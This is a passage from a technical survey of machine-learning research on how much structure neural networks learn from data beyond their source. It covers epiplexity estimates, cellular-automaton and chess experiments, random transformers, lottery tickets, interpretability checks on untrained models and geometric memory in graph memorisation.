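The estimate is easy to calculate from an ordinary training run, but it isn't rigorous. The 24 bits and the 16 bits are upper limits on the lengths of the shortest possible codes, so the 8-bit difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the difference between those lengths. There is also no 8-bit message from which the receiver could rebuild the network.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter estimator that does produce such a message. A student network generates candidate batches from its own probabilities, using a random seed that the receiver also has. A teacher network, usually of the same design but trained on real data, picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on the chosen batch. The message only needs to contain that batch's position in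 the list of candidates, because the receiver can generate the same list.

The number of bits needed to send each choice is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If the student gives "tea" and "coffee" equal probability and the teacher prefers "tea" by three to one, sending a particular word takes 1 bit, while sending a word drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities takes about 0.19 bits. Once the two agree, sending a choice takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is. Qiu and colleagues found that, for networks with 100 million parameters, this method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the full prequential code.

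Finzi and colleagues report that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times as large as the stricter one on their data sets, but that the two rank the data sets in mostly the same order. The stricter method is two to ten times slower. It also describes the student rather than the teacher, and its message can only grow, so it still counts anything the network learned early and later forgot.

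### Three rules of eight bits each

Elementary cellular automata are a good test case because their generating process is short. An automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues gave transformers the state of 64 cells and trained them to predict the state 48 steps later. They did this for three rules, using networks of many sizes, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output.

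| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | The same as rule 30, with the cell and its left neighbour exchanged | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, 48 steps shift the pattern 48 places, since an even number of reversals cancels out. The networks learned this almost at once. They made no progress under rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computing power.

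Rules 30 and 54 are equally long, so the length of the generating program cannot explain the difference. Rule 54 produces small patterns, called gliders, that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that can't carry out all 48 steps in a single pass can still predict much of the result by recognising the gliders and learning what happens when they collide. A catalogue of these patterns and their collisions is much longer than the eight-bit rule. However, the claim that the networks learned such a catalogue is an interpretation, because the evidence consists of losses and code lengths.

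A further experiment supports this reading. One group of networks had to predict the state after 64 steps directly. Another wrote out the state after every fourth step before giving the final one. With little computing power, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose as they grew. Beyond a threshold of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight states never had this advantage.

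Here, more computing power made the structure disappear, because the gliders were useful only to a predictor without enough computing power to run the simulation. Finzi and colleagues base their definition of emergence on this contrast. Two observers with different time limits need equally long programs to predict a single step, but as the number of steps grows, the observer with less time needs an increasingly longer program than the other. They have not proved that the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, meets this definition. They also expect natural data to behave differently, with more computing power revealing more structure at any scale likely to be feasible.

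### What the reader of a murder mystery must infer

The argument that seems most relevant to text is one Finzi and colleagues quote from a 2019 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a murder mystery, the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it, which the author never had to do because the author chose the murderer first and then invented the clues.

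Inferring how a story was generated can take more computation than generating it. Suppose an author picks the butler, the cook or the gardener as the culprit, each with equal probability. Muddy boots then appear in the hall with a probability of 80 per cent if the culprit is the gardener, and 10 per cent otherwise. Writing the story takes two random draws. A reader who sees the boots has to compare all three explanations, which the author never does, to find that the probability of the gardener being the culprit is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. With twenty hidden yes-or-no facts instead of one choice among three suspects, the reader would face more than a million combinations, and would need either a lot of time or a cleverer method.

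In general, a source that first draws a hidden state z and then produces text x is easy to run, but the probability of the text is

P(x) = Σ P(x | z) P(z),

with a sum over every possible hidden state. Training by likelihood rewards a good approximation to this sum. The same difference appears in the random hierarchy model, where generating a sentence means expanding a tree of hidden choices and predicting one means working back up it. Nor does it depend on predicting one token at a time. The variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, has a separate component for inferring hidden states, which it doesn't need for producing samples.

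Finzi and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, they ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, removed up to five cells from the starting state, and had a network predict the result. With h cells missing, there are 2^h possible starting states. The loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible. The computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried every candidate and dropped those inconsistent with the output. Measured epiplexity rose with h, although the only change to the generating program was that it deleted some cells.

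The other setting used Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Every sequence had its own table of transition probabilities for eight symbols. The network's input was the table with some rows missing, followed by a sequence drawn from the complete table. Where a symbol's row was missing, the network had to estimate the probabilities by counting which symbols followed it in the sequence, instead of reading them from the table. If A had occurred 20 times and C had followed it 15 times, the probability of C after A was likely close to 75 per cent.

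The networks learned to read the table first and to estimate probabilities from counts later, and their final losses matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher when some of the table's rows were missing than when all or none were, because only the mixed case requires both methods. The program that generated the data never estimates a probability from counts, so the networks learned a method that their source lacks.

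This is clear evidence against the idea that a model can only copy its source. It applies less directly to novels. Crime writers reread their drafts and consider what a reader will suspect, so human authors may do much of the inference that Sutskever's example assigns to the model. A network that reaches a merely good loss may also have learned a shortcut, such as how often the least likely suspect is guilty.

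### The same chess games in two orders

An observer with unlimited time gains exactly as much information from learning x and then y as from learning y and then x. For an observer with limited time, the order can matter a great deal. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way permutations, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They show that the total time-bounded entropy is higher in the hard direction, by a gap that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

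They looked for a similar effect in games from the chess site Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The moves determine the final position, so in the first version a model that tracks the game can predict it easily. In the second, the model has to find moves that lead to a given position.

Networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters predicted the second version less accurately and learned more structure from it. The gap vanished when training used little computing power, when the networks probably learned only surface patterns common to both versions. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the networks given the position first did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

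Both versions contain the same games and the same Shannon information, so the difference comes from what a bounded learner has to do to predict them. Here, to "create" structure means to make it usable. Training on the second order gave a worse loss but produced representations that made it easier for a network to learn to evaluate a position. The comparison covers only one domain and two follow-up tasks, and on one of those tasks the order made no difference.

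### Text against images

Finzi and colleagues also compared natural data, using 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a fixed computing budget for each. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most information overall. More than 99 per cent of the images' information was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues also found that text scored higher than images on their estimator, and that random strings and endlessly repeating ones both scored very low.

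For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues combined the loss-curve estimate with published formulas for how loss falls as training data grow. If computing power is no constraint, the epiplexity of D tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to the loss curve for each kind of data. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion tokens. A trillion tokens then contain about 6 × 10¹⁰ nats of structure, or roughly 11 gigabytes, and about thirty times as much noise. Ten times as much text would contain only about five times as much structure.

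These figures depend on how the data are encoded. The estimated epiplexity of the images rose considerably when a separate program first converted them into visual codes, perhaps because the networks no longer had to deal with individual pixels. The ranking of text and images therefore applies to the particular encodings and networks used.

### Does the structure exceed the source?

High epiplexity in text does not show that the trained model has a longer description than the process that generated the data. Eight bits specify a cellular automaton, but no one knows how long a description of the people who wrote the web would be. It could easily exceed 11 gigabytes. The model would then be a rough summary of its source, which would fit the view that training recovers existing order.

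The clean demonstrations all use artificial data, and the general theory is weaker than they are. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with ever higher epiplexity exist, but their theorem guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. In the proof's construction, the best model is also at most a fixed amount longer than the program that generates the data. The construction pairs a random input with a version of it scrambled using a secret key, and the generating program has to contain that key. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that no such limit applies in general, but they have not proved it.

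The definition of epiplexity raises a further difficulty for artificial data, because it allows any program that runs within the time limit. One such program contains code that runs rule 54 and then trains a network on the output. Simulating the rule takes far less computation than training, so this program would take only slightly longer than training alone and would produce an equally good predictor. It would be short, and its length would not depend on how much the network learned. The estimators exclude this program because they cover only training runs in which the receiver doesn't have the rule. Finzi and colleagues list their restriction to neural networks as a source of error, though they expect it to have little effect on how data sets compare.

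The structure measured for rule 54 therefore exists for a learner that sees the output and lacks the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the concept to markets, similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Epiplexity is deliberately defined relative to the observer. The gliders were implicit in rule 54 in the way that theorems are implicit in axioms, but the network still had to build a description of them, since nothing in the rule's eight bits lists a glider. Whether the network created this structure therefore depends more on the meaning of "create" than on what the network did.

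The estimates also vary with the network that serves as the observer. Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss, and the larger ones had shorter codes, even with a hundred times as many parameters. Part of the reason is that rebuilding a larger network takes more computation, so the observer has more time. Two models that predict equally well can therefore contain different amounts of "structure", and an estimate means little unless the network and computing budget are specified. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same text, its code kept growing as the model began to memorise, so the estimates make sense only for a single pass through fresh data.

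### Closed and open pipelines

Li and colleagues answer the data processing inequality in a different way. They point out that it binds only a closed pipeline, in which everything the model learns comes from the original data. If training also uses an outside signal S, such as a proof checker, a program's test results or a fixed judge, the limit becomes

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X) + I(W; S | X).

The last term is the information the signal adds to the corpus. Random sampling adds none by itself, but it supplies a range of attempts from which the signal can select.

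Without such a signal, a model that trains on its own output can only keep or lose information. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. In one version, the model had to guess the requirements and was trained in each round on its own earlier verdicts. It rejected more answers every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

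Ordinary training on a fixed corpus is a closed pipeline, so this argument does not show that such training adds information about the world. Proof checkers are also a problem for the argument. The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so an observer with unlimited time would learn nothing from the checker's verdict. The verdict is informative only to someone who can't work it out quickly, so the argument again depends on a bounded observer.

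*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) addresses the same puzzle by treating training as an irreversible process that takes finite time. It derives a minimum cost for turning a distribution of possible starting networks into a distribution of trained ones. Okanohara regards the theory as complementary to epiplexity because it concerns the cost of reaching structure, while epiplexity measures how much structure is available.

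The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 show how much computation can add. In October, OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. In November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's report, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Mathematicians already had the axioms from which such proofs follow, but no one had written the proofs down. However, these results don't show what training on text alone can do, because they also involved other computation. Li and colleagues credit major advances in reasoning to further training with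 automatically checked rewards, and a run of several days adds a long search. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to compare the same network with and without these additions.

Data selection tests more directly whether epiplexity measures something useful. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. Five data points are too few to settle the matter, and the correlation was only borderline significant. The researchers then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose the training mixture during training. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten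 tasks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best existing selection method and 42.2 without selection. For smaller models, the lead over the existing method was only 0.1 points.

Su and colleagues also had one copy of GPT-2 write training data for another, and rewarded the writer for text that increased the learner's estimated epiplexity. The loop used no checker and no new text. After the usual additional training on each task, the learner's average score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But a writer that received no reward and never changed raised the score to 76.0, so about three-quarters of the gain did not come from rewarding epiplexity. The learner also became worse at predicting real text, as the data processing inequality would lead one to expect of a closed loop. The extra computation may have made some of what GPT-2 already contained easier to use.

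The same procedure produced essentially no improvement when both networks started from random weights instead of GPT-2's. Computation helped only when the networks had already learned something to build on, and in this experiment they had learned it from human text.

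## How much a randomly initialised network already contains

A network with random weights already processes text, though it is useless as a language model. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers combine that information. Some researchers think that such a network happens to contain useful procedures, and that training works partly by finding them and connecting them to the right inputs.

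Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested the idea directly. They built two-layer transformers on the GPT-2 design, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, and froze all the layers between the embeddings and the output vectors at their random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's position, and the output vectors. For one task, that left about 204,000 trainable numbers and 25.2 million frozen ones. If such a network masters a task, its frozen layers must already have been able to perform it, given a suitable way to encode the inputs and read the outputs.

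### Arithmetic, brackets and children's stories

The first task was modular addition, in which the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199. In the recall task, the network saw up to 30 markers, each paired with a value, then saw one of the markers again and had to supply its value. The other two tasks were adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of up to 60 brackets was balanced. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random starts. "Width" is the number of entries in each vector.

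| Task | Frozen layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Frozen layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

At the larger width, freezing the layers did not reduce performance. The fully trained network's lower score on brackets is probably due to poor training settings. The network's design also mattered, since a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored only 53 per cent on ten-digit addition.

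For modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles, as embeddings in fully trained networks do. A circle suits this task because you can add two numbers by adding their angles, and going past 199 brings you back to the start. The random layers could use this arrangement, but it had to be learned by training the embeddings.

Networks with frozen random layers did much worse on tasks that require a lot of stored information. Zhong and Andreas made a random table that assigned a number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, so each entry took 9 bits to store. The table was generated independently of the frozen layers, so they could not already contain any of it. A fully trained network of width 128 memorised 80.5 per cent of the entries, or 2.88 bits per trainable weight, while one with frozen layers memorised 4.5 per cent, or 0.41 bits per trainable weight.

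Text fell somewhere in between. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, the best network with frozen layers reached a loss of 2.64 nats, against 1.35 for full training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and about 4 equally likely tokens, respectively. With 10 million trainable parameters, the frozen network did about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. It wrote mostly grammatical sentences and kept mentioning the boy and the tower of blocks in its prompt, but the story made little sense. Guessing evenly over the 10,000-token vocabulary would give a loss of 9.2 nats, so the frozen network achieved most of the reduction that full training did. The first part of that reduction is easy, though, because learning which words are common lowers the loss a great deal.

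### Finding a small space that works

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation for these results subspace selection. Training the embeddings steers the network's activations into a few directions along which the random layers happen to compute what the task requires. In modular addition, 10 directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73 per cent of the variation among the embeddings, compared with 42 per cent in the fully trained network. The 10 most variable individual neurons accounted for only about 3 per cent, so the computation was spread across the whole network. In the recall task, however, the fully trained network was the more concentrated of the two.

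This account explains why width matters. A random layer acts differently on every small subspace, and a wider layer offers far more of them to choose from. The account also predicts that frozen networks should fail when a task needs many dimensions at once. To test this, the researchers trained frozen networks of width 512 to imitate small random transformers of various widths. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

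So these random layers contain procedures for addition and recall, in the sense that the right encoding is enough to make the layers carry them out. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually develops these procedures into those of the trained network or forms the latter in an entirely different way.

### Winning tickets

Older research reached similar conclusions by deleting weights. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values and trained again. These much smaller networks could match the full ones. They compared the original network to a large batch of lottery tickets, a few of which win because their starting values happen to suit the task.

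Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets still needed training. In 2019 and 2020, groups led by Hattie Zhou and Vivek Ramanujan searched random networks and found subnetworks that already performed well, without changing any of the weights they kept. According to Zhong and Andreas, these subnetworks could rival fully trained networks.

Other groups later found winning tickets in transformers, including the language model BERT. But in larger image networks, Frankle and his colleagues had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, because resetting them to their initial random values no longer worked. The first steps of training had evidently added something that the random initialisation lacked.

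In 2020, Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a close approximation to any given smaller network, and that deleting weights is enough to uncover it. Suppose a connection in the smaller network has a strength of 0.2, and the random network has four parallel weights in its place: 0.7, −0.4, 1.1 and −0.9. Keeping only the last two gives a sum of 0.2. Four weights have 16 subsets, and each additional weight doubles that number, so with a few dozen weights, some subset has a sum extremely close to almost any strength.

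The theorem suggests that it means little for a random network to contain a solution, because the same network also contains approximations to networks that add incorrectly or generate text in a language that doesn't exist. Choosing which weights to keep picks out the useful one, and that choice depends on the data.

### Counting the bits in a choice

It is possible to put a number on this. Let R stand for n random weights, X for the training data and M for the mask, the list of n decisions to keep or drop. There are 2ⁿ possible masks, and therefore

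I(M; X | R) ≤ n bits.

Selection can thus carry up to one bit from the data per weight, or about 3 megabytes for a network with 25.2 million weights. If the search has to keep exactly a tenth of the weights, the limit falls to about 0.47 bits per weight, because fewer masks qualify. The 2.88 bits per weight in the memorisation test were only about three times the most that any mask could carry.

The number of bits a task requires depends on how rare the successful masks are. If one mask in 2ᵇ works, selecting a working one takes b bits. When half of all masks work, b is 1, and it is fair to say the random network already does the task. When one in a million works, b is about 20. For an arbitrary table, b has to grow with the number of entries the network reproduces, since a random network is not biased towards the right ones.

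The count also shows why luck can't replace training. Someone who draws a million random networks and keeps the best gains at most 20 bits from the data, and each extra bit requires twice as many draws. A search that uses the loss to adjust millions of decisions together can gain far more. The coding scheme that Qiu and colleagues devised uses the same principle. A student generates batches at random and a teacher picks from them, so only the teacher's choices convey information.

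Selecting from a random network is a form of learning. The random weights hold no information about the world and take almost no space to describe, so nearly all of the description length comes from the mask or the trained embeddings. The random network still contributes ready-made computation, sometimes a good deal of it.

### Features that stay put and features that move

Theorists describe the role of the random start in another way. Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the random starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little, then

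f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The slopes ∇f(x; θ₀) depend only on the input and the random initial weights, so they act as a fixed set of features. Training only changes how much each one counts. This is the fixed-feature regime, also called lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change both the slopes and the network's internal representations.

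Very wide networks can easily end up in the first regime. If an output adds up 10,000 hidden units, each with an activation of about 1 and an output weight of about 0.01 in size, then raising the output by 1 only takes an increase of 0.0001 in each weight, about 1 per cent of its size. With 100 units and weights of about 0.1, each weight would have to change by about 10 per cent. The size of the starting weights and the learning rate also affect how far the features move.

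The evidence about language models points to feature learning. Their embeddings start in no particular order and end up in circles and curves, which could not happen if the representations stayed where they started. When Zhong and Andreas trained only a transformer's output vectors, leaving every internal feature at its random value, it got 0.4 per cent of new modular additions right, about what guessing would achieve. That condition is stricter than lazy training, which also lets the inner weights shift slightly. But even with trained embeddings, freezing the inner layers nearly doubled the loss on children's stories.

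Much of a network's random start can survive training. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how a small change to the starting weights of a handwritten-digit classifier would affect its final weights. The network had 4,810 weights, and along about 3,000 independent directions in the space of weights, training preserved the change almost exactly.

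By that measure, training left the weights unchanged along nearly two-thirds of the directions in which they could move. Yet changing the final weights along these directions had almost no effect on how the network classified digits. Training restricted to these directions made no progress, while training restricted to the others worked about as well as usual. The random values survived where changing them would not have helped the network fit the data, so their survival is weak evidence about where its useful structure came from. A digit classifier this small can't settle the question for language models, but it shows that how far the weights move is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

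### Readable features in untrained transformers

Researchers often look for learned structure with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate each of the model's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. If one is active mainly on words about funerals, a researcher might reasonably conclude that the model has learned a concept of funerals.

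A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers mostly use language models to interpret them. One model takes passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses this description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the feature. These judgements are scored, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

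Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks with random weights. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, and another was the model before its first training step. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings and output vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

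In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did somewhat worse. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, where a feature active on only one token scores 0. The averages below cover the 16 example features they published for each of four versions of the largest model.

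| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Interpretability score | Token spread, layers 0 and 4 | Token spread, layers 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Random, except embeddings and output vectors | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Entirely random | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Sixteen features are a small sample, but the contrast in the last column is large and matches the trend the researchers report for their full data. In the trained model, features from later layers covered many tokens, including one that was active on the beginnings of surnames. In the random models, later features still responded to only one or a few tokens. One was active only on the ampersand and got a perfect score because it is so easy to describe. The score rewards simplicity, so a model that has learned more abstract features can score lower. In these examples,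 the late features of the trained model averaged 0.75, and those of the random model with trained embeddings averaged 0.93.

The noise control helps to explain where the readable features come from. A random network gives each token a fixed vector, and its layers transform that vector without destroying it. In the simplest case, suppose that an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse combination with new directions. The autoencoder can still find z, which records which tokens are in the text. When noise replaces the embeddings, a token no longer has a consistent vector, and the readable features vanish. The autoencoder therefore mostly recovers the text itself from a random transformer. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can make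 their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine how much each effect contributes.

Other measures separate trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares Pythia-1B before and after training. The trained model's features scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability. But a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activations sorted 94 per cent of texts correctly with the trained model and 84 per cent with the untrained one. The untrained model probably did so well because the words in a text often reveal its category. The trained model also did clearly better on a test of removing misleading correlations, though Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later found that test too unreliable to use.

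*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports a cleaner separation between trained and random models, using a measure of how unevenly an autoencoder's directions share the available space. For a copy of the small model SmolLM2-135M with random weights, the measure stayed near its minimum, and the trained model exceeded it in all ten layers tested. The comparison covers a single pair of models, but the same training recipe produced both autoencoders, so the recipe can't account for the difference.

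Randomness in the autoencoder itself can also go unnoticed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and accuracy in picking out known concepts from 0.72 to 0.69. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found at most 9 per cent of the features.

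A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that training produced anything, unless the same method fails to find it in a random network of the same design. The order of the weekdays passes this test because random embeddings lack it. So do the features in Heap and colleagues' trained models that were active on many different tokens and still fitted a short description. The random models had almost none of these. In those models, the more tokens a feature covered, the worse its description tended to fit.

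## What gradient descent adds beyond the training signal

The counts in a corpus largely explain the structure of word embeddings. But when different settings of the weights predict the training data equally well, they have the same loss. Which one training reaches then depends on the learning procedure, including the scale of the random starting weights, the step size and the length of training.

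### Two ways to memorise a graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for such a case in pure memorisation. They used graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, like the junctions and roads of the imaginary town. The network is given one node at a time and has to predict a neighbour. Learning some of the edges doesn't help it predict the others, so it has to memorise them all.

One way to do this is associative memory, which works like a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary embedding Φ(u), unrelated to the embeddings of other nodes, and a layer W between input and output records which nodes go together. The score for node v after node u is

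Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

In the simplest version, each node's embedding has a 1 in that node's position and 0s elsewhere, and W is a table with a 1 for each edge and 0s elsewhere. The network can use this table to find any node's neighbours, but the entry for two nodes without an edge between them is 0 whether they are two steps apart or two hundred.

Geometric memory stores the edges in the embeddings themselves. The score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), so neighbours need similar vectors. Nodes two steps apart also tend to have fairly similar vectors, because both resemble the node between them. The embeddings thus reflect distances across the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together in training.

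### One path out of ten thousand

The difference matters most on a path-star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 to defeat models that predict one token at a time. Many separate paths of equal length lead from a single root. The network is given the last node of one path and has to write out that path, starting from the root. Almost all the difficulty is in choosing the first node after the root, because each later step has only one possible continuation.

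Noroozizadeh and colleagues used three graphs, with 5,000 paths of five nodes, 10,000 of six and 10,000 of ten, counting the root in each path. The second graph has about 50,000 nodes. They trained a 12-layer transformer on every edge in both directions and on the complete routes for three-quarters of the paths, then tested it on the remaining paths, which it had seen only as separate edges. It chose the correct first node up to 100 per cent of the time, and far more often than chance even on the harder graphs. With 10,000 paths, a random guess is right 0.01 per cent of the time. The transformer also succeeded when only the first step counted towards the loss, so it didn't need feedback from the later steps.

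This would be very hard to learn with a lookup table. Before producing any output, the network would have to look up the node before the last one, then the node before that, and so on back to the start of the path. Only the final answer affects the loss, so a chain with one wrong lookup scores no better than a chain that is wrong throughout. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal from partial progress. When the researchers tested this by freezing the embeddings at their random values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

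With geometric memory, one comparison is enough. In the successful networks, the last node of each path was embedded closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, even for the test paths.

### Why not a lookup table?

The map also appears in networks trained on the edges alone, as noted earlier, so practice in finding paths may not be what produces it. When the researchers then trained such a network on the first step, it quickly reached high accuracy on unseen paths, but its accuracy soon fell as that training continued.

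A shortage of space doesn't explain the map either. On small graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes, the researchers used a simple network with embeddings of 512 numbers. When they froze the embeddings and trained only the layer in between, the network memorised every edge, so it had room for a lookup table. A map formed when the embeddings could change as well, even without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and might otherwise have favoured a more compact solution.

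The map isn't easier to find than a lookup table, either. With frozen embeddings and a high learning rate, the network learned a working lookup table in two steps of gradient descent. Maps took 100 steps or more.

The remaining possible explanation is a preference for short descriptions. Listing the neighbour of each node in a ring of 15 takes 15 × log₂ 15, or about 59 bits, while a map that places the nodes on a plane takes about 87 by the paper's formula. If the list has to include each edge in both directions, it grows to 117 bits and the map becomes shorter. But small transformers also formed maps when they saw each edge in only one direction, when the list was the shorter description.

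This last argument is weaker than the others because it compares only two codes. A program with the ring structure built in would need only about 35 bits to specify the order of the nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, might explain the preference.

### Four nodes in a row

To find out where the maps come from, the researchers removed the middle layer. The resulting model has one vector per node, and the product of two vectors is the score for an edge. Let V be the table of these vectors, T the true probability of each neighbour and P the model's current probability. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the vectors by

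ΔV = ηGV, where G = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

The difference between true and predicted probabilities is the same quantity that drives the training of a language model.

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, is small enough to work through by hand. Node 1 always leads to node 2, and node 2 leads to node 1 or node 3 with equal probability. If the random starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, each node's vector has a far larger dot product with itself than with any other node's vector. The model then predicts that every node follows itself, and G starts out as follows.

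| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −2 |

This table has four eigenvectors. A training step multiplies each of these patterns by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so a pattern with a very negative eigenvalue fades quickly. The last column shows how much of each pattern would be left after ten steps with η = 0.1 if G stayed the same.

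| Values for nodes 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue | Left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 1, 1, 0.72 | 0.08 | 108% |
| 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1 | −0.92 | 38% |
| 1, −0.72, −0.72, 1 | −3.08 | 3% |
| 0.72, −1, 1, −0.72 | −4.08 | 0.5% |

The first pattern has nearly the same value at every node and carries little information about the graph. The second, called the Fiedler vector, orders the nodes along a line. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same construction to arrange a network's hidden neurons in a row.

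With the second pattern alone, node 1 has a product of 0.72 with node 2, −0.72 with node 3 and −1 with node 4. The training data did not distinguish between nodes 3 and 4 in relation to node 1, since neither ever followed it, but the embeddings place node 3 closer to node 1. They also preserve the original edges, because each node's highest scores, excluding its score with itself, are always with its true neighbours.

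In a real run, G changes as the predictions improve. Its eigenvalues rise towards zero, and those of the broadest patterns reach it first, so these patterns stop shrinking while the others continue to shrink. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this on several small graphs. Their model had 100 dimensions, but for a ring and a grid it ended up using only two.

Broad patterns generally encode long distances because they have the largest eigenvalues. If A is the table of edges, Aˡ counts the routes of l steps between each pair of nodes. It has the same eigenvectors as A, with each eigenvalue raised to the power l, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate as the routes get longer.

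This is a spectral bias, but it works differently from the one Karkada and colleagues described for word embeddings. There, the model learns the weaker patterns after the stronger ones, unless it has too few dimensions or training stops early. In the two-layer graph model, longer training removes the weaker patterns. The biases differ because the theory for word embeddings uses a squared-error loss and the graph model uses cross-entropy.

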